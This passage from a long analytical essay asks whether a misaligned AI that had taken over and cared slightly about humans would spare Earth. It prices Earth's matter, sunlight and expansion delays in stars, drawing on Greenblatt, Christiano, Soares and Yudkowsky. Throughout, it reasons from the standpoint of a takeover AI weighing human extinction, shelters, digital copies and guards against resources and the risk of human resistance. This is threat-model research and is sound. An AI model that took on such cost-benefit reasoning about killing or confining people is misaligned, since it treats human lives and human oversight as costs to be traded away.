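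Suppose keeping the whole Earth adds 1,200 to the concave term, and keeping half its surface adds 900. The totals for keeping all of Earth, half its surface or none of it are then 1,200, 901 and 1,000, so the agent keeps all of it. If both concave values were a third lower, at 800 and 600, the totals would be 800, 601 and 1,000, and the agent would keep none. The middle option wins only if it is almost as good for people as keeping the whole planet, because it adds only 1 to the linear term.

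An AI that wants Earth's surface for a data centre, by contrast, can get almost everything it wants while leaving people a reserve, so a reserve is a plausible compromise. A reserve is hardly worth considering for an AI that wants Earth's raw material, because that material extends deep below the surface and the AI could get far more of it by moving people to a shelter somewhere else.

### How specific is the concern?

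In all these calculations, the analyst has to decide what would satisfy the concave term. "It cares a little about humans" could mean any of the three options Greenblatt gives in Redwood Research's notes. In descending order of resources required, they are preserving Earth, sheltering people, and keeping only digital copies of them.

| What would satisfy the concern | A cheap way to provide it | Does the concern protect Earth? |
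|---|---|---|
| Earth as it is | Leaving the planet alone | Yes, if it is strong enough |
| The people now alive, in their bodies | A shelter, on Earth or elsewhere | No |
| The minds of those people | Digital copies on a computer | No |
| Something resembling people | New simulations | No |

The bottom row comes from a reader of the same notes, who thought a partly successful attempt to make an AI care would almost always go wrong this way. The AI would run crude simulated humans that praised its work around the clock. This would satisfy the concave term completely, even if every actual human were dead.

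*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives more examples. An AI that cared slightly about free people getting what they want might build them a small habitable world. Or, if it decided it couldn't spare the matter, it might scan everyone's brain and leave the copies to themselves in a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They expect most forms of slight caring to lead to something people wouldn't want, partly because an AI's other preferences would also shape what it did. They compare this with conservationists, who might remove parasites and deadly mosquitoes from the nature they wanted to preserve if they could.

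In his reply to Christiano, Soares grants that humanity might get a small future on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or in an alien zoo. Both outcomes involve moving people, so neither gives an AI any reason to leave Earth alone. He also doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces humanity with an optimised facsimile. People who expect the same behaviour from an AI can therefore still disagree about whether it would "spare humans".

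A more specific concern can be worse for people, however. Suppose the weights are fixed and an AI values each person as much as a billion kilograms of computer. If any safe home will do, the AI keeps people alive in shelters, which use only 8,000 kilograms per person. If it cares only about people living on Earth as it is now, keeping them means leaving 7.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms per person unused for computers, so it takes the planet apart and they die.

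An AI might also prefer Earth but accept a shelter as second best. Preserving the whole planet instead of a shelter then means giving up B·(E − h) in value, nearly as much as giving up all of Earth's matter. The AI therefore preserves the planet only if it values people on Earth that much more than the same people in a shelter.

Earth would be safer if the AI cared about what people want, because many of them insist on staying on Earth. A commenter under *on eating the sun* expects that, given some democracy and respect for human rights, a large majority would probably choose to keep their bodies and stay on Earth. An AI that gave full weight to this wish could no longer satisfy its concern for people by replacing them with digital copies. Greenblatt's definition of death also depends on what people want. He counts scanning and copying people against their will as killing them, unless they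 would accept it on reflection.

A concern that respects consent can require a lot of matter even if few people refuse to leave. If 99 per cent of humanity agrees to move, the 80 million people who stay still need a whole planet. Keeping Earth then uses as much matter as if everyone had stayed, and a hundred times as much for each person who stays.

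## Pricing Earth's sunlight

An AI that leaves Earth's matter alone could still take its sunlight. How much the AI gives up by not taking that light depends on whether it has to keep people fed, keep the planet's surface in daylight or keep the Sun burning, and on whether it wants the Sun for its light or its mass. The amount ranges from a few parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output to nearly all the matter in the Solar System.

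### Collectors around the Sun

The Sun shines in every direction, so an agent that wants all its light has to surround it with collectors. The physicist Freeman Dyson described such a structure in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) and suggested that astronomers might look for one around other stars. He calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a shell 2 to 3 metres thick. Dyson wrote of a "spherical shell", but a solid one would be very unstable. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, he soon told his critics that he had meant a swarm of separate collectors in orbit. People now use "Dyson sphere", "Dyson shell" and "Dyson swarm" more or less interchangeably for a layer of collectors that catches most or all of a star's light.

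The Sun's output is about 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts. If the resource is power, R in the standard objective equals this output. Reserving a share f for humans lowers the AI's linear term by B·f·R, where B is the value of one watt.

### Food or daylight

The smallest estimate covers the power needed to keep human bodies running. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky allows 100 watts per person, which comes to 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people, or about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

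But people have to get those 800 gigawatts as food. If crops store 1 per cent of the light that falls on them, growing that food takes 80,000 gigawatts of light. Humanity also uses about 18,000 gigawatts today for everything else. The total is about 2.5 parts in 10¹³, which is over a hundred times Yudkowsky's figure but still tiny. It would support people in shelters with lit farms, but not forests or oceans.

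Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, more than 200,000 times the power that human bodies use. This is 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the share that MIRI says would be lost by leaving a hole in the shell.

The essay specifies sunlight "not transformed to infrared". This matters because a Dyson sphere has to radiate away all the energy it receives, as the astronomer Jason Wright explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). An Earth outside a closed shell would therefore receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared instead of daylight. It would stay warm, but plants can't live on infrared. Earth would cool only to the extent that the AI stored the energy or beamed it somewhere else.

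### How large the gap has to be

MIRI's fraction is the share of the sky that Earth covers as seen from the Sun. A gap of that size would have to follow Earth around its orbit. The AI could instead leave a band open all the way around the shell. A band as wide as Earth looks from the Sun would take up about 0.004% of the shell, roughly 90,000 times as much as the moving gap.

Both fractions are calculated as if the Sun were a point, but it is a disc 109 times as wide as Earth. Light from the edge of the disc crosses the shell far from the line between the centres of the Sun and Earth, so the gap has to be much larger for the whole Sun to be visible from Earth.

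How much larger is a matter of simple geometry. The formula and the table below are the author's own calculation, not published results. Let Earth's distance from the Sun be 1. The Sun's radius is then 0.00465 and Earth's is 0.0000426. The bundle of light that travels from the whole Sun to the whole Earth narrows steadily on the way, and where it crosses a shell at distance s, its radius is

g = 0.00465·(1 − s) + 0.0000426·s

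A round gap of this radius takes up g²/(4s²) of the shell. A band that reaches a distance g on either side of Earth's orbital plane takes up g/s.

| Distance of the shell (Earth = 1) | Moving gap, parts per million of the shell | Fixed band, share of the shell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 440 | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1.1% |
| 0.39 (Mercury's distance) | 14 | 0.74% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.056% |
| Just inside Earth's orbit | 0.00045 | 0.0043% |

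The bottom row repeats the two smaller fractions because a shell that almost touches Earth needs a gap no wider than Earth. For a shell at 0.3, the moving gap must be about 65,000 times larger than MIRI's fraction, and the band about 250 times larger than 4 parts in 100,000.

The smaller gaps would leave Earth dim or dark. At 0.3, a moving gap with MIRI's fraction of the shell would expose so little of the Sun that Earth would get about 15 millionths of its normal daylight, roughly six times the light of a full Moon. The narrow band would let through about half a per cent, making noon about as bright as an office.

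Shrinking the shell's radius from 0.3 to 0.1 AU makes the moving gap take up about 15 times as much of the shell, so the AI gives up more sunlight to keep Earth lit if it builds closer to the Sun. It still has a reason to build close, because Wright finds that the best use of mass for an agent with limited material is generally a very small, hot Dyson sphere.

### Catching the light that misses Earth

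Only about one part in 65,000 of the light that passes through the moving gap at 0.3 AU would hit Earth. The AI could catch the rest with more collectors farther out. The linear term would then lose little more than the light that Earth receives, which MIRI puts at 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same is true of the band, although it would need a complete ring of outer collectors, which would take more material.

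Optics could do the same job. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) mentions a reversed telescope, which takes in light through a small opening and sends it out through a larger one in a narrower beam. An opening covering MIRI's fraction of the shell would take in just enough light for Earth. But no mirror or lens can make light look brighter than its source, so the telescope's outer end would have to look as large from Earth as the Sun does now.

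Giving Earth full daylight takes at least 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ of the Sun's output, but a simple hole loses far more. The figure of 4 parts in 100,000 matches neither the minimum nor the loss from a simple hole. A plain band at 0.3 AU loses 1.1 per cent of the Sun's output, and a band with outer collectors loses far less than 4 parts in 100,000.

The AI could also light Earth artificially. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a LessWrong post, notes that an AI nice enough to leave Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources. If the collectors turn a third of the light they catch into power, and the lamps waste none of it, full daylight takes about 1.4 parts in 10⁹ of the Sun's output. This is three times the minimum, but about 20,000 times less than the plain moving gap at 0.3 AU. Letting people see the real Sun therefore takes much more of its output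 than giving them daylight, unless the AI builds the outer collectors or the telescope.

### Keeping Earth cool

Even a gap of the right size wouldn't be enough to preserve Earth's climate. The shell would still give off nearly all the Sun's energy as infrared, so Earth would get its normal sunlight through the gap and about as much energy again from the hot collectors surrounding the gap. By a rough calculation, twice the energy would make Earth about 50 °C hotter, before counting any effect on clouds or ice.

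The AI could avoid this extra heat by pointing the collectors' radiators away from Earth, or by placing a shade that blocked heat from the shell but let sunlight through. Either would need equipment but hardly any of the Sun's output, because Earth fills so little of the sky as seen from the Sun. Lighting Earth with lamps has the same problem, since the lamps would add heat when a closed shell would already supply as much as the Sun does now.

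Another way to preserve daylight is to put the collectors beyond Earth's orbit, where they don't block any, but they would still warm the planet. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates how a sphere of solar cells would affect Earth. A complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would raise Earth's temperature by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

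Peters also describes a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance, which would generate 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. He told pv magazine that it would cover 22 per cent of the full sphere. This design may suit a civilisation that wants a lot of power and has no way to cool its planet. An AI with an unlimited use for power would give up the other 78 per cent of the sphere, about 70 times what the plain band at 0.3 takes up. It would do much better to build more collectors and cool Earth.

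### Earth's light while the shell goes up

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how fast a civilisation with automated factories could build a swarm. Their design turns half of Mercury into mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining and launching of the next, so the work speeds up exponentially. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material moves in the last four.

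If the AI made no allowance for Earth, the sunlight reaching Earth would follow the same schedule. It would hardly change through year 27 and would drop by a few per cent in year 28, with most of the loss coming in the last two or three years. If the AI also sent nearly all the energy away from the Solar System, the land would freeze within months and the oceans over centuries.

For most of this time, leaving a gap would barely reduce the energy the AI collects, because it could put each new collector somewhere else. Only once the rest of the shell is full does the AI lose all the energy it could have collected in the gap. Normal daylight in year 25 is therefore weak evidence that the AI intends to spare Earth.

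### Keeping the gap open

The AI can't keep a fixed band clear with a one-time decision if its collectors orbit freely. Every orbit circles the Sun's centre, so a collector on a tilted orbit passes through the plane of Earth's orbit twice each time round, as Lacki (2025) points out for belts of collectors in general in *Ground to Dust*. A swarm needs tilted orbits to catch light that leaves the Sun towards the north and south, and all of them cross the band.

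Collectors that don't orbit could avoid this. A very light reflector can hover above the Sun if the pressure of sunlight balances its weight. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) shows that a static swarm of such reflectors is generally unstable, but a dense cloud of them around the star can in principle stabilise itself. A cloud with a band cut through it might behave differently.

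To avoid blocking Earth's sunlight, orbiting collectors would instead have to steer around the gap or turn edge-on to the Sun while crossing it. At 0.3 AU from the Sun, a collector in nearly the same plane as Earth would be in the gap for about six hours each time it overtook Earth. The swarm as a whole would again lose about 30 millionths of its working time.

Collectors also break down and drift. Lacki estimates that without guidance, collectors in a full swarm with random orbits would collide often enough to destroy the swarm within about a year. An AI with a swarm would therefore have to steer and repair its collectors whether or not it cared about Earth. Sparing Earth would add only the manoeuvres for the gap and the loss of the light that passes through it.

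But the AI has to keep giving up that sunlight. The gap in the swarm stays open only if something keeps clearing it, so the AI's concern for people has to outweigh what it gives up every year, not just in the year it builds the shell. With a fixed weight on that concern, the gap could close after a thousand years just because the AI had found a better use for power.

### When the AI wants the Sun's mass

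All these prices assume that the Sun keeps shining. An AI that can build computers from any matter would have reason to use the Sun as raw material, since the Sun contains about 99.9 per cent of the Solar System's mass. If the AI has to leave the Sun burning to light Earth, it gives up almost all the matter nearby.

Leaving a smaller star would still take a lot of resources. The red dwarf in Lacki's table of example stars has a fifth of the Sun's mass, and a planet would have to orbit it at about one-thirtieth of Earth's distance from the Sun to get as much light as Earth does.

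Artificial light makes a far greater difference. Suppose the AI takes the Sun apart but lights Earth as brightly as now for 5 billion years, about as long as the Sun would otherwise last. That takes 2.7 × 10³⁴ joules. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy, so the AI would need about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of hydrogen, or 2 parts in 10¹¹ of the Sun's mass. Even if it wasted nine tenths of the energy, it would need only 2 parts in 10¹⁰.

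The Sun is such an expensive lamp because it shines in every direction and fuses only a small part of its hydrogen. (The Sun's gravity also holds Earth in its orbit. The planet would stay there if the AI kept the new machines spread evenly inside the orbit, but not if it shipped them to other stars.)

### What each option requires

With fixed weights, an option is worth paying for if

A > B·f·R, or A/B > f·R

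A is the value of that option to the concave term, and A/B is that value in watts. The table gives the threshold A/B must exceed, both for humanity as a whole and per person, for a population of 8 billion. The shell is at 0.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun.

| What the AI provides | Share of the Sun's output, f | A/B must exceed | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for human bodies alone | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 100 watts |
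| Shelters with lit farms | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10¹⁴ W | 12 kilowatts |
| Full daylight, with the spilled light caught | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 22 megawatts |
| Full daylight from lamps | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ W | 65 megawatts |
| A plain moving gap | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10²² W | 1.4 terawatts |
| A plain fixed band | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 4 × 10²⁴ W | 520 terawatts |

If the AI wants mass instead, R is the mass of the Solar System and B is the value of a kilogram. Leaving the Sun burning requires A/B to exceed 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, while taking the Sun apart and lighting Earth by fusion requires A/B to exceed only 4.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms.

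An AI that valued each person as much as a gigawatt of power would provide lamps or leave a gap with collectors behind it, but it wouldn't leave a plain gap, which takes 1,400 gigawatts per person. If it also had a use for Earth's matter, it would have to count the value of that matter against any option that keeps the planet whole.

With a relative weight, the condition is A/b > f. An AI confined to the Solar System and willing to give up at most a millionth of the Sun's output would accept any of the options in the first four rows, but not a plain gap. If it could reach a hundred billion Sun-like stars in each of a billion galaxies, each share would be 10²⁰ times smaller. Even leaving the Sun burning would then take only about 10⁻²⁰ of the mass within reach, so an AI willing to give up the same fraction would accept every option.

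## Costs that grow with the total: delay and risk

An AI that spares Earth by leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors loses the same number of watts whether it owns one star or a billion. But sparing Earth might also delay the AI's departure for other stars, and the loss from that delay depends on how many stars it could have reached.

The woman's hour of cooking has the same kind of cost. If a hot lunch is worth 40 coins more to her than a cold one, she cooks when she earns 10 coins an hour but not when she earns 41.

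### The largest total at which the AI spares Earth

Let t be the delay in years that sparing Earth causes, and r the fraction of reachable resources that the AI loses for each year of delay. The delay then lowers the linear term by B·R·r·t. Sparing Earth might also lower the AI's chance of securing the total, for example because someone might stop it. If that chance was close to 1 and falls by e, the expected loss is a further B·R·e. On the other side, the concave term gains A·ΔV, where ΔV is the change in v. The agent spares Earth if

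A·ΔV > B·R·(r·t + e)

With fixed weights, it does so only while the total is below

R = A·ΔV / (B·(r·t + e))

In the earlier cases with fixed weights, a larger total did not reduce the resources that went to the concave term. Here, a larger total can reverse the agent's decision. With the same values, an agent that would spare Earth if it could reach one galaxy might destroy Earth if it could reach a million.

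With a relative weight, B is b/R, and R cancels:

A·ΔV > b·(r·t + e)

The loss grows in proportion to the total, but the value of each unit shrinks in the same proportion, so this agent makes the same decision no matter how many resources it can reach.

### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

The fraction r is above zero because space is expanding. The *event horizon* is the distance beyond which nothing leaving now can arrive, even at the speed of light. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that this horizon exists only if the expansion accelerates, and that most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond our horizon.

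In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls everything inside this horizon the affectable universe. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, not counting the expansion of space, and shrinks by about one light year a year. In percentage terms, a sphere's volume falls three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or about 2 parts in 10¹⁰.

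Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives a figure near the bottom of that range for the number of stars our radio signals will eventually pass, about 2 × 10²¹. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or about a quarter of a galaxy per month.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that the case for hurrying depends on the share of galaxies lost to delay, rather than the number. Waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and a year's delay would make up for the galaxies it lost if it made the spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. This advice suits an agent that measures its gains as a share of the total, but an agent with fixed weights that is deciding whether to wait for the sake of something else has to consider the number of galaxies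 lost.

These figures could be wrong. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no horizon, and delay would put no galaxy permanently out of reach. If it accelerated much faster than the standard model predicts, the AI would have less time for everything. Other civilisations may also reach some of the stars first, and Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that this is harder to rule out for larger regions.

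The rate r also depends on which total is being counted. An AI that never leaves our galaxy loses starlight by waiting, but no stars, because gravity holds the galaxy together. If it only collects the Sun's light for the 5 billion years or so that remain, a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion, which happens to match the loss from expansion. If it can use the Sun's whole mass, the loss is about 7 parts in 10¹⁴, because the Sun turns very little of its mass into light each year.

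### Earth worth a million stars

Suppose an AI with fixed weights values sparing Earth as much as a million stars, so that A·ΔV/B is 10⁶. Let the delay be one month and e be zero. Then r·t is 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and the limit is about 6 × 10¹⁶ stars.

Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so the limit equals the stars in about 300,000 galaxies of that size. It is also about 6,000 times the 10¹³ stars that Bostrom allows for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. But the affectable universe has at least 16,000 times as many stars as the limit. The AI would lose at least 17 billion stars by delaying a month, so it doesn't wait.

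A million stars is a generous value for Earth. Earth's matter is worth about 3 millionths of the Sun's, and leaving the whole Solar System alone would mean giving up only one star. An AI that valued Earth at a million stars would accept any of those losses but still refuse to wait a month. An estimate that counts only the matter and sunlight humans use therefore leaves out nearly all of what the AI would lose by sparing Earth, unless the AI can spare Earth without delaying its departure.

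Faster spacecraft are worse for humans because they let the AI reach more stars, so it loses more by waiting. Ord notes that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can reach a tenth as far, and so a thousandth as much matter. The yearly percentage loss is nearly the same at any speed above about 2 per cent of the speed of light. If the affectable universe contains 10²² stars, the AI in the example spares Earth only if its ships average less than about 1.8 per cent of the speed of light.

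The AI may also have a quicker way to save people. Suppose moving everyone into shelters takes two days and is worth 900,000 stars to the AI, while preserving Earth takes a month and is worth a million. Choosing Earth over shelters then adds 100,000 stars of value and about 28 days of delay. The AI preserves Earth if it can reach fewer than about 6 × 10¹⁵ stars, uses shelters if it can reach between that number and about 8 × 10¹⁷, and does neither if it can reach more. The shelter option lowers the limit for preserving Earth by a factor of nine.

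### Is the delay really a month?

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive in their bodies would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the total loss at well below a billionth, most of it from this delay. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano, who puts the loss between a billionth and a trillionth, also guesses that the delay would be "more like a month than a year".

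Ord's rate makes it possible to convert between the two kinds of estimate:

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 days | 1 trillionth |
| 1 month | 17 trillionths |
| 1 year | 200 trillionths |
| 5 years | 1 billionth |

Greenblatt's and Christiano's figures are consistent with this. A one-year delay would lose only a fifth of a billionth of the total, and the delay would have to last five years for the loss to reach the upper end of Christiano's range.

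The length of the delay is much harder to check than the rate. Christiano says it depends heavily on how the AI's growth unfolds. He mainly worries that industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate, which he considers more important and more plausible than a shell around the Sun. He thinks the views common at MIRI would imply a delay of hours or days instead of months, because progress would be much faster under them, but he finds those views implausible.

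Soares gives the opposite reason for haste in the same essay. An AI could burn the biosphere for energy, which would let it think or build faster and reach a few more galaxies before they cross the cosmic horizon. Christiano accepts that this would help slightly but calls it a rounding error compared with the limits that keeping the climate habitable would place on industry.

Sparing Earth delays the AI's ships only if it slows whatever determines when they leave. If the AI needs another year to design them anyway, it can keep Earth's industry cool during that year without delaying its departure. And if a few small probes can build everything else once they arrive, the AI might launch them before its factories damage the planet much. In both cases t could be close to zero, and an AI with fixed weights might spare Earth after all.

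### A small risk costs more than a long delay

For an agent with a linear term, losing everything with probability e is as bad as losing a fraction e of everything for certain. At Ord's rate, a one-in-a-billion risk is therefore as bad as five years of delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom makes a similar comparison for humanity, arguing that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of never colonising space by one percentage point. Ord's rate would make the acceptable delay closer to 50 million years.

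The table uses the same one-month delay and million-star valuation, and adds a risk. The last column shows the largest share of the total that an AI with a given relative weight must be willing to give up for Earth.

| Fall in the AI's chance of securing the total, e | Delay that costs as much as this risk | Fixed weight: largest total at which it spares Earth | Relative weight: A·ΔV/b must exceed |
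|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 × 10¹⁶ stars | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 days | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ stars | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 in a billion | 5 years | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ stars | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in a million | 5,000 years | 10¹² stars | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 100 | 50 million years | 10⁸ stars | 0.01 |

With a relative weight, the size of the total doesn't affect the AI's choice, but risk still does. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything for Earth would wait nearly five years but wouldn't accept a one-in-a-million risk.

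Soares argues that humans would pose a risk because they could build a rival AI, and that taking humanity apart would be easier than watching it closely enough to prevent this. Christiano replies that this matters for weak AIs but hardly at all for very powerful ones. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance that humanity seriously inconveniences it to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion adds that several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with that person's body.

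Each guard takes a fixed amount of resources, while the expected loss from a given risk grows with the total, so an AI with a larger total can use more guards. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent, and each thousandth of a star's worth of guards removes 63 per cent of what remains. An AI that can reach R stars adds guards until the next one would use as much as it saves in expected losses. The AI then loses about 0.040 stars to guards and remaining risk together at R = 10¹⁶, and about 0.054 at R = 10²², an increase of about a third for a total a million times larger.

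This works only if more guards always reduce the risk further. Any risk that no guard can remove is again multiplied by the whole total. At R = 10²², a remaining risk of one in 10¹⁵ means an expected loss of 10 million stars, ten times what Earth is worth to the AI in the example. No agent could measure a risk that small, so an AI with fixed weights and a very large total might base its decision on little more than a guess.

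The value of e could also be negative, since Greenblatt thinks that killing fewer people might help an AI, for instance by keeping human allies on its side for a while. If sparing people raised the AI's chance of success by just 2 parts in 10¹¹, the gain would more than make up for a month's delay. Even an AI that cared nothing for humans would then have a reason to spare them for as long as the gain lasted.

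### One point for a life, 1,000 for a star

A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses, so it values all 8 billion people as much as 8 million stars. The reader expected the AI to slow its expansion to spare people, because 8 million stars are worth much more to it than the Solar System and much less than everything it could reach.

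Eight million stars are 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the reachable total if there are 10²¹ reachable stars, and 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ if there are 10²³. A month's delay loses 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, 2,000 to 200,000 times as much. The AI would delay for people's sake, but only by 21 minutes if there are 10²¹ stars and 13 seconds if there are 10²³.

A month's delay would be worthwhile only if the AI valued each person at roughly 2 to 200 stars. The reader's comparison with the Solar System is correct but doesn't settle the matter, because the AI is choosing between humans and a very small share of everything else, not between humans and the Solar System.

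Greenblatt's relative definition of a small motivation avoids this problem. An AI willing to give up a billionth of the total would accept sixty times the loss from a month's delay. His conclusion about cost therefore holds for a relative weight, but it holds for a fixed weight only if the weight is enormous or the delay is close to zero.

### Impatience, races and neglect

Greenblatt lists three situations in which a small motivation of the kind he describes wouldn't be enough. In the first, the AI is in a hurry for its own reasons, so a month's delay loses it much more than one part in a million.

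An AI doesn't have to be very impatient to meet this condition. Losing a millionth of the value each month is a loss of about 0.0012 per cent a year, so a star the AI gets in 58,000 years is worth half as much to it as one it gets now. With a relative weight, such an AI spares Earth only if it would give up more than a millionth of everything, which is 60,000 times the share a perfectly patient AI would have to be willing to give up.

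With fixed weights, impatience can have the opposite effect. Because this AI cares so little about the distant future, galaxies that take millions of years to reach are worth almost nothing to it. At close to the speed of light, it can reach most of our own galaxy while the stars there still keep much of their value, so its total is equivalent to something like 10¹¹ stars. A month's delay then costs it 100,000 stars. If it values Earth at a million, it waits, although a patient AI with the same valuation would not. (This assumes that it doesn't discount the value of keeping people alive as well.)

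Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely in the first place. An AI that wants results soon gains less from a plan that takes years and has more reason to accept a deal with humans.

His second exception is a race between AIs that can't coordinate. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and each will end up with a share of space in proportion to its industry. If one pauses for a month to protect Earth, the other's industry becomes twice as large, and the first AI's share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of all the space, about 10 billion times what the universe as a whole loses in a month.

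If both paused, neither would lose its share, and together they would give up only 17 trillionths of the total. Two AIs that would each sacrifice a billionth for Earth would therefore both prefer a joint pause. But each would gain a sixth of the total by breaking an agreement to pause while the other kept it, so they need a way to enforce the agreement.

Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. Another commenter on his essay thinks several AIs could agree to divide the universe. AIs that can enforce such a division should also be able to enforce a month's pause, provided at least one of them cares enough to ask for it.

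The third exception is neglect, where the AI cares slightly about humans but never acts on it. Greenblatt finds this plausible but unlikely. Neglecting humans is more dangerous than neglecting most small priorities because the AI can't correct it after a delay. For example, if the AI first considers the climate when the oceans are already boiling, its patience and wealth no longer help.

### From costs to probabilities

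Greenblatt's overall estimates are rough personal judgements, published by Redwood Research in notes he calls low-effort. If misaligned AIs take over, he thinks literal human extinction is about 25 per cent likely, and he expects about 50 per cent of people to die on average.

He estimates an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they care themselves or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that this motivation isn't enough, for the three reasons above, so the chance that it exists and is enough is about 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8). After allowing for stronger motivations and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at 25 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 per cent.

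The rest comes from other causes. He gives a 4 per cent chance that AIs cause extinction because they actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. If expansion doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

The 85 per cent depends on his relative definition of a small motivation. If half of those motivations were fixed exchange rates, too low to justify any delay once the AI can reach billions of galaxies, the chance that a small motivation exists and suffices would fall from 68 to 34 per cent. Nobody has evidence that would establish this proportion, so the final numbers can't be much more reliable than the guess about what kind of weight an AI would have.

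In 2023, Christiano similarly estimated that a takeover had closer to a 50 per cent than a 99 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

A critic of Greenblatt's notes argued in 2026 that the outcome would more probably be either few deaths or near-total extinction than something in between, and put expected deaths given a takeover at around 89 per cent. One reason was that people would resist rather than let industry make the planet uninhabitable, and the AI would then either lose or remove the threat completely. Another was that societies hold up under attack until their defences fail, after which losses rise steeply. The critic compared this pattern to fatal airliner crashes, of which about half kill everyone on board and only a few kill an intermediate share.

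The airliner comparison is weak evidence about an agent that chooses its actions, but the argument about resistance fits the calculation well and implies that e differs between the options. An AI that keeps Earth habitable gives people less reason to fight than one that boils the oceans and offers shelters to the survivors. In the shelter example, suppose resistance adds a one-in-a-billion risk to the shelter option only. The AI then loses about 60 times as much by choosing shelters as by waiting a month, and it values people in shelters less than people on Earth. Shelters are therefore never the best option, and the AI either preserves Earth or saves nobody.

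Whether resistance adds even that much risk depends on how powerful the AI is when its industry starts to threaten the climate. If it already has complete control, as Christiano's very powerful AI does, resistance makes almost no difference and the middle option remains plausible. If the AI doesn't yet have complete control, the critic's two extremes are more likely.

The 89 per cent also depends on which outcomes count as takeovers. The critic gave a 29 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction, an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. If half of all people die in the second outcome, the average share killed across the first two alone is about 89 per cent. The estimate therefore seems to include almost no takeovers in which nearly everyone lives, though a small motivation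 and a delay that sacrifices little are supposed to make those likely.

The critic's last objection was that a rogue AI might not calculate at all. Today's AI systems often defy people when they lapse into something like delusion or malice, and a future system that did the same might kill everyone even if this badly damaged its own plans. Knowing how many galaxies a month's delay would lose wouldn't let anyone predict what such a system would do.

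## Checking that the objective is really a sum of the right terms

The woman with 100 coins hires a steward to run her household and tells him to save as many coins as he can, but forgets to mention meals. He saves all 100 coins and she goes hungry. Her own objective gives this outcome a score of 100, whereas three meals and 85 coins would have scored 123. An analyst who predicted the steward's spending from her objective would wrongly expect him to buy three meals, because he follows a different objective.

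Every result so far assumes that the agent maximises A·v(x) + B·y and that v measures what the analyst thinks it measures. Both assumptions need checking before anyone relies on x*.

### Is the term there at all?

A term with A = 0 gets nothing, however large the total is, as with Bernard Arnault and the $77. A relative weight doesn't help, because the largest share the agent would give up is A/b, which is also zero.

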